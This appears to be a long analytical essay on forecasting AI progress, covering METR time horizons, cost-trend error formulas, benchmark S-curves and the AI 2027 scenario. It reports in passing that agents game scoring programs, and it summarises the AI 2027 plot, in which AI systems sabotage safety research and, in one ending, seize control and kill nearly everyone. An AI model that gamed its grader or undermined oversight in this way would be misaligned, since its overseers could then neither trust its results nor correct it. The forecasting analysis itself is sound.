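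Three months later he and his co-authors had changed their minds, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a higher standard than automated coding, because a company would have to prefer a research staff made up entirely of AI systems to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

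The cause was a single new estimate, made by METR on 5 November, that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The authors convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8), which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

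METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A speed-up of 1.2 would fall within that range, while 2.4 would suggest that even the new dates may be too late.

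Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

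Mowshowitz thinks forecasts have moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suggests that many people are reacting belatedly to what the AI companies had been saying for months. Ramez Naam disagrees more fundamentally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

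METR and Naam measured different things at different companies, so both could be right. Scores on well-specified tests may be rising twice as fast while messy research projects remain hard to hand over to AI. The models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which neither source measures directly.

### Models compared with surveys

Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, called Cotra's report the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew, but thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. Later events support both judgements. Readers could trace much of Cotra's likely error to one growth rate and recalculate the forecast. But the complexity of her model didn't prevent that error, and using more inputs gave her more chances to make one.

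Sarma and colleagues want such models tested as rigorously as climate models or economic projections, by outsiders independent of the companies whose future is being predicted. They think trends in computation have predictive value because they follow from the economics of chips and from large investments. Cotra's record on spending and prices fits that view, but the argument doesn't extend to the newer models, whose most important input is how much AI helps the staff of two or three companies. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but writes that treating training computation as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

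Forecasters can reasonably revise their dates often, and Lifland has moved his both earlier and later, which is a better sign than the surveys' steady drift in one direction. But when several forecasters move their dates by a year or more within a week because of one report, their earlier distributions were probably too narrow, or their new ones give that report too much weight.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, while AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about twenty years later. By December 2024, the researchers' date had moved close to hers. The two targets differ, and the researchers may have moved away from the correct date, so this shows only that Cotra anticipated the change in expert opinion.

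## Extrapolating measured trends

Cotra's model and those of the AI Futures Project all assume that some growth rates measured in the past will continue. A simpler method uses only the measured trend. The forecaster plots a quantity against time, fits a line and reads off the value for a later year. Measurements of AI capability go back only a few years, so nobody can yet check a twenty-year extrapolation of them. The records for solar panels, transistors and dozens of industrial chemicals are long enough to test the method.

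### How well cost trends have predicted costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially, in which case the two formulas give the same curve. A third formula, which combined the two laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped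 it from the comparison, a sign that its extra term had been fitting noise.

Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

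*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between their forecasts is only weak evidence that either is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds τ to the variance, and because the estimated drift is slightly off, which adds τ²/m. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, then:

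variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

When the trend is estimated from seven yearly changes, the typical forecast error is √(10 + 100/7) = 4.9 times the yearly noise at ten years and √(20 + 400/7) = 8.8 times at twenty. At twenty years, about three-quarters of the error variance comes from uncertainty about the trend.

The next table applies the formula to three technologies, using the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond report. The last two columns express the error as years of normal progress.

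| Technology | Expected fall in cost over ten years | Typical error at ten years | The same error in years of progress | Error in years at twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150-fold | factor of 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 | 7.4 | 13 |
| DNA sequencing | 4,400-fold | factor of 60 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

A forecast of transistor costs could be wrong by a factor of three and still be only two or three years early or late. The same method predicts much less precisely when solar modules will reach a given price, even though the error in their price is smaller, because solar prices fell more slowly relative to their random variation.

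These error estimates are somewhat too small. A forecaster also has to estimate the noise, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With seven changes (m = 7), that raises 4.9 and 8.8 to 6.0 and 10.8. Shocks also tend to come in runs, with one good year following another, and the squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Together, these corrections make the typical error about 1.7 times as large. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the runs by tuning one parameter to the data, and their predicted errors then matched those in more than 6,000 hindcasts, some of them twenty years long. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

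The test favours extrapolation in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time could not have made that selection, because it depends on later data.

Farmer and Lafond also use nuclear power to show how badly experts can forecast. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends, but point out that the accuracy of their own method is known, while the accuracy of expert opinion is very hard to assess.

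### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Capability, unlike cost, has no natural unit, so METR measures it in human working time. Its tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

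METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while it times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this produced no usable time for 29% of the tasks, for which METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Because the professionals don't know the project beforehand, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the code.

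An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. The number α measures how capable the system is, and β measures how much its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success. The calculation doesn't use the time the AI itself takes.

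A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would take over a year to reach 12 hours. Taken literally, the curve behind these figures gives a 99% time horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

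If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% time horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a tenth as long, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found such differences among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

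### Doubling times and the choice of window

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January, after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows the recalculated doubling times and what each would mean if growth continued from a time horizon of 16 hours, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

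| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year (new suite) | Time to reach one working year | Time horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years | 3,200 working years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years | 2 million working years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years | 20 billion working years |

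(METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the first row of the new suite uses their old scores.)

Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes seven doublings, so the choice of window changes the date by only two years. At four months per doubling, a rounder figure that some press reports use, those seven doublings take 2.3 years. Over ten years, the same choice changes the answer by a factor of several million. Numbers that large are meaningless because no human project has taken 20 billion working years, which leaves nothing to compare such a system with.

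METR's new task suite lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested a different source of error, the human timings. Allowing for failed attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the timings could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months of progress at METR's rates. Such an error therefore matters much less to a long-range forecast than an error in the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled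 people, a bias that the analysis couldn't test and that might affect the doubling time too.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, also extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a working year, and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The paper acknowledges that this range covers variation among the models but not the uncertainty about METR's tasks.

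From February 2025 to February 2026, measured time horizons grew faster than the original trend of one doubling every seven months predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. On the original trend, the best model a year later would have had a time horizon of about 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so even the lower bound is above the forecast. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027.

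A forecaster who had used only recent data would have been more accurate. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for costs, where forecasts improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. Older data help unless the underlying rate has changed, in which case they mislead. The rate for AI seems to have risen around 2024, which would leave only two or three years of relevant data for forecasting the next ten.

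### Why the line may not continue to a working year

METR warns on its web page that its 228 tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a few failures.

Cheating makes this worse, because agents sometimes pass tasks by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, and changes their scores. How it scores them can greatly change the estimated time horizon, because the fitted curves are shallow. For example, raising Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, and its odds of success at every other task length by the same factor, would lengthen its time horizon from 12 hours to about 17.

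Even if the measurements were perfect, the trend might not extend to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes people doubles. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did.

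They don't dispute that METR's estimates have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the pattern found up to about 30 hours to hold for much longer tasks. Moving from week-long to year-long tasks might require few new skills, as Lifland argued in defence of his accelerating curve, or many. None of the existing tasks is long enough to show which.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that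 required judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits an objection to the original suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score every task in the suite, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks of this kind. Companies can train models on such tasks in bulk, so the time horizon may be growing fastest on the work that is easiest to measure.

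Data from real work partly support the objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, roughly METR's long-run pace or faster.

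The level was much lower, though. OpenAI's agents had a 50% chance of success on tasks of perhaps two to three hours, while a model released in February reached 12 hours on METR's suite. If this gap stayed constant and task length doubled every four months, real work would lag about nine months behind the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, but he looks at 80% success rather than 50%. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. When success varies this much between kinds of work, the overall rate can pass 50% quickly and then take a long time to reach 80%, because the weak areas hold it down. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates, and they would rise if staff got better at choosing which tasks to give to agents.

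Finally, growth might slow. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to guess at a ceiling, but it also means that the data could look the way they do now shortly before growth slows. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. If part of the acceleration came from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on it, that part will end when the share stops rising.

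A trend can also bend upwards. An earlier study, *Think Fast*, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could do without first writing out their reasoning. It predicted that this time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the test suite, but even the bottom of the plausible range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

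### S-curves and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model gets right, and percentages are harder to extrapolate than time horizons. In the standard statistical model of tests, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the test-taker's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Suppose every question on a benchmark is equally difficult and the best AI model's ability rises by two units each year.

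| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Forecast from a line through the two previous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | – |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 22% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 126% |

The scores trace an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Progress seems to take off in year 3 and stall in year 5, although ability rose by the same amount each year. The straight line is far too low at first, happens to be right in year 4 and then predicts an impossible score. Someone looking at the benchmark could conclude in year 2 that the problem was decades from being solved, and in year 5 that AI had stopped improving.

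Converting the scores to log-odds solves the problem in this example, because the log-odds rise in a straight line. It works less well for scores near 0% or 100% on a real benchmark. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 correct answers to 99 raises the log-odds from 3.9 to 4.6, so one lucky guess can look like four months of progress at the rate in the table. Forecasters therefore need a supply of harder tests and a way to put old and new tests on the same scale.

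Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index by combining results from many benchmarks and estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A high score on a hard test raises a model's rating more than the same score on an easy one, and the index remains usable after models reach the top of any single benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian describe the drawback of this approach. A point on Epoch's index corresponds to nothing outside the index, whereas METR expresses ability in human working time.

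Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's trend also steepened around then, but the two results aren't independent. Both cover many of the same models, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction, as could Moore's and Wright's laws.

Epoch's index is also the basis for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been twice as fast as in the nineteen months before. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, one could argue that there was only a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasters outside the companies usually have data only on public models, so they may notice a change in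 the trend months late.

Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a one-point gain near the top of the index represents as much progress as a one-point gain lower down. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps in METR's time horizon were not equally difficult, and such a problem is harder to spot in an index with no outside unit.

### Extrapolating over ten to twenty years

Farmer and Lafond had enough data to forecast solar module prices 17 years ahead. They used 33 yearly changes in dollars per watt, a measure with a fixed meaning, and had checked their method on dozens of similar technologies. They still estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

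METR's series is much weaker on every count. It covers about seven years, and METR devised the measure only in 2025, after most of those years had passed. Its best-known version covers software and closely related work, and the largest values already exceed what the 228 tasks can measure.

The error formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends, and the noise in Farmer and Lafond's data is about three-quarters of the yearly drift. If the time horizon since 2019 behaved the same way, a ten-year extrapolation would typically be off by nearly four years of progress, and a twenty-year one by nearly seven. The corrections for estimated noise and runs of shocks raise these errors to six or seven years and about twelve years. The time horizon has grown faster than any cost in their data fell, so this estimate applies their result outside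 the range they studied. The formula also assumes a constant underlying drift, which METR's own figures call into question.

A ten-year extrapolation would have some value even with errors of that size. A forecast that an AI system will complete a certain kind of software project in 2036, with an error of six years, would be definite enough to plan around. But this applies only to tasks like those in the test suite. For such tasks, the trend deserves considerable trust two or three years ahead, because seven doublings at any of METR's rates take less than four years. Twenty years ahead, it mostly shows that very large changes are possible.

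Extrapolation has an advantage over intuition because it starts from measurements, unlike Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy. Trend lines have also compared well with expert opinion on AI lately. The seven-month trend fell about a year behind actual progress within a year, while AI researchers' median date for solving a major mathematical problem was probably wrong by decades. This comparison is indirect because the two forecasts concerned different achievements. Tournaments can compare the methods directly by entering a trend line alongside the human forecasters.

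Even an accurate capability trend is not a forecast of social transformation. METR itself says that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate every job. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge that builds up over months and results that can't be scored automatically. In METR's experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

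Solar power had a similar gap between the measured component and the whole system. The price of modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980, but a working installation also needs mounting, wiring and labour, and Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs fell more slowly. Similarly, a company using an AI agent has to check its work, give it access to company records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and METR's time horizon doesn't measure any of this.

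## Writing dated scenarios and planning with them

A trend line shows how one quantity changes but not how people respond. If AI agents begin to finish month-long software projects, companies will reorganise, competitors will try to catch up and governments may intervene, all of which will affect what happens next. Scenario writers try to include these reactions by describing one possible future as a dated sequence of events.

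### Writing one year at a time

Herman Kahn made scenarios a tool of policy analysis while working at RAND in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war with hydrogen bombs, so Kahn had no record to study and instead wrote out how one might start, escalate and end. He took the word "scenario" from the film industry. He and Anthony Wiener later used the method in *The Year 2000* to work out, step by step, how a situation could arise and at what points someone could still prevent it. Their main projection, which they called "surprise-free", continued the trends of the 1960s, though they admitted that thirty years without surprises was unlikely. They added variations for more peaceful and more disordered worlds.

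In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote contrasting scenarios for the oil market, including one in which prices rose steeply, and asked managers how their investments would do in each.

Kahn and the Shell planners mainly wanted to prepare people for several futures. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to describe the single most plausible one he could think of. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023 that could follow from it, and continued year by year. He argued that most authors write stories backwards, arranging events to reach an ending they have already chosen. Writing forwards reduces the temptation to do this but can't remove it, because an author who expects AGI within the decade will still have that in mind while writing about 2024.

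Errors accumulate in a dated scenario because each year builds on the years before it. If each year of a five-year scenario has a 50% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier years were, the chance that all five are right is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account, and that some of its steps seemed implausible even to him, but that he could think of nothing better.

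### How "What 2026 Looks Like" turned out

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the text year by year with Kokotajlo. The table uses their verdicts.

| Year | In the 2021 text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Introduces "bureaucracies", in which AI models call on one another and check the results | Developers later built agent frameworks that work much like this |
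| 2023 | Hype builds, and revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Right; OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion by the end of the year |
| 2024 | The US restricts chip exports to China, the chip shortage eases, models stop growing much and AI propaganda spreads | The US acted in 2022, the shortage worsened, companies trained some bigger models and there was less propaganda than Kokotajlo feared |
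| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer instead of making them bigger, and train agents on games such as Diplomacy | Right about longer runs and agents, wrong about how developers would train them |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and political camps use separate internets | Assistants arrived and Kokotajlo puts chatbot users in the billions, but the internet did not split |

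Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed exceptions. Neither grading is independent, because Kokotajlo took part in one and co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander. Collier says she is a moderate by instinct and found the result unwelcome, so her praise carries a little more weight.

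Nobody has extracted every prediction from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and counted how many came true, as Arb did for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The results would depend heavily on the grading rules. Kokotajlo predicted export controls on chips, which few people were discussing in 2021, but he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow an error of about ten months here, and he was off by about twenty. A lenient grader would still give him credit for seeing that chips would become a matter of national security.

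His best predictions were about the technology. He says he made them by asking what the obvious next step would be once a tool existed. For example, a model that predicts text can generate it, so it can be made into a chatbot, and a chatbot that can write notes to itself can work through longer problems. He also says he was lucky to get the years right.

The predictions about society were worse, as they were for the futurists. In 2021 several large technology companies seemed to be using content moderation to favour the political left. Kokotajlo expected them to use AI to do this better, and their opponents to build rival platforms, each with its own AI. Instead, many companies became more neutral, and some of their leaders supported Donald Trump. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but says its effect could be as large as he predicted and have gone unnoticed. Outsiders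 can't check this because the platforms don't publish the data.

Some of his errors came from leaving out costs. He expected assistants to play video games with their users because developers already knew how to train AI on games, but he had not worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process the images. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, although he says his predictions about them were too imprecise to grade.

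Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gives no probabilities for individual events, so a Brier score can't be calculated. It also lacks a baseline. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed account from 2021 that did better. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't test the scenario's accuracy, because hardly anyone had written such an account. He wrote his for a workshop where other people also wrote scenarios. Readers would tend to remember the one that came closest, so a fair estimate of the method's accuracy would have to include the others.

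### The plot and the date of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the same method for *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback among the scenario's sources. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed co-author Eli Lifland about the plot and the choices behind it.

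In the scenario, AI makes software progress at AI companies 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later the leading American company, called OpenBrain, has nearly automated coding, and China steals its model. AI systems then design better successors, which do the same, and within about a year this produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. After an employee leaks the evidence, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it votes to keep racing, and by 2030 AI systems with their own goals control the economy and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI, partly through luck.

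None of the authors was confident that this would happen in 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors set the story in 2027 because they saw it as one of the most likely single years. The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the date with a 50% chance (the median), as in this invented forecast:

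| Arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 49% |

Here 2027 is the most likely year of arrival, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 23%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The most likely year comes before the median because a project can be delayed by decades but can't finish much earlier than the present.

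Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a scenario's dates too early. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who picks the more likely outcome each month will never include one, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. A war, a financial crash or a government ban would delay AI, so a scenario without any of them will tend to move too fast. Lifland thinks the authors should probably have included more surprises, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

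The authors also chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His view changed before publication, but moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The authors settled the timeline first, and used the forecasting models published with the scenario mostly to explain their reasoning afterwards.

Several newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds, because they compared the scenario's most likely year with the authors' newer medians. Some also mistakenly attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.

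### Measuring the pace of "AI 2027"

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 by estimating the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 matches the scenario, and 0.5 is half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted.

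OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

The overall figure of about 65% depends on how the authors combined the measures. Seven of their fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. They grouped the predictions by category and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66%. Weighting all fifteen equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly used categories because most of the uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, but this choice changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

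The score for METR's time horizon depends on which of the authors' curves one uses. The pace was 0.66 against the curve they published in April 2025, which contained an error, and 1.04 against a central curve from the model that was supposed to produce the published graph. The authors report both scores, but readers in 2025 saw only the erroneous curve.

The authors gave a low score to AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which matters most to the rest of the story. When a critic pointed this out on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo replied there that the effect was growing about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting level than he had assumed. If he is right, the milestones that depend on this effect should be late by a roughly fixed amount, whereas slower growth would make the delay keep getting longer. Nobody measures the effect directly, so his reply depends on the authors'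 own estimates of it.

Dividing a scenario's elapsed time by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives a date. In *AI 2027*, the rapid improvement from automated coding to superintelligence spans all of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

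Most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 were accurate, but some were easier to make than others. The authors correctly expected that AI agents would be able to order food or edit a spreadsheet but would struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would be much more useful. They admit that their description of how companies train chatbots was already true when they published it. They predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the actual lead was closer to zero to two months.

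By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the project removed older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that it had predicted badly. However, removing its computing predictions for late 2025 could have lowered the estimate. Revenue had clearly overtaken the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. He calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

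The authors consider the chapter for early 2026, about automated coding, very accurate, and the one for the middle of the year less accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a national priority, but the authors had seen no sign of either. They also gave OpenBrain security strong enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, a standard they doubt Anthropic or OpenAI has met. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion. AI seems more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it.

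By November, the authors had put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's uncertain estimate of faster progress. A pace measured over a few months may therefore not hold for years.

### Detail and probability

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, yet readers often find it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion, but the forecasters rated it about three times as likely. The invasion made the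 suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

*AI 2027* is open to this criticism. Lifland credits much of its success to Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Better prose attracts readers but doesn't make the events more likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully developed story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts with probabilities.

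His defenders can reply that a story doesn't have to be right in every detail to be useful. If the ten steps are independent, the chance that at least eight happen is 68%, which might satisfy a reader. But this helps only if it doesn't matter which steps fail. In *AI 2027*, the ending might hardly change if China failed to steal the model, but nothing after mid-2027 would follow if AI never learned to do research without people. For a conclusion that needs five particular steps, the relevant figure is the product of their probabilities, regardless of the other steps.

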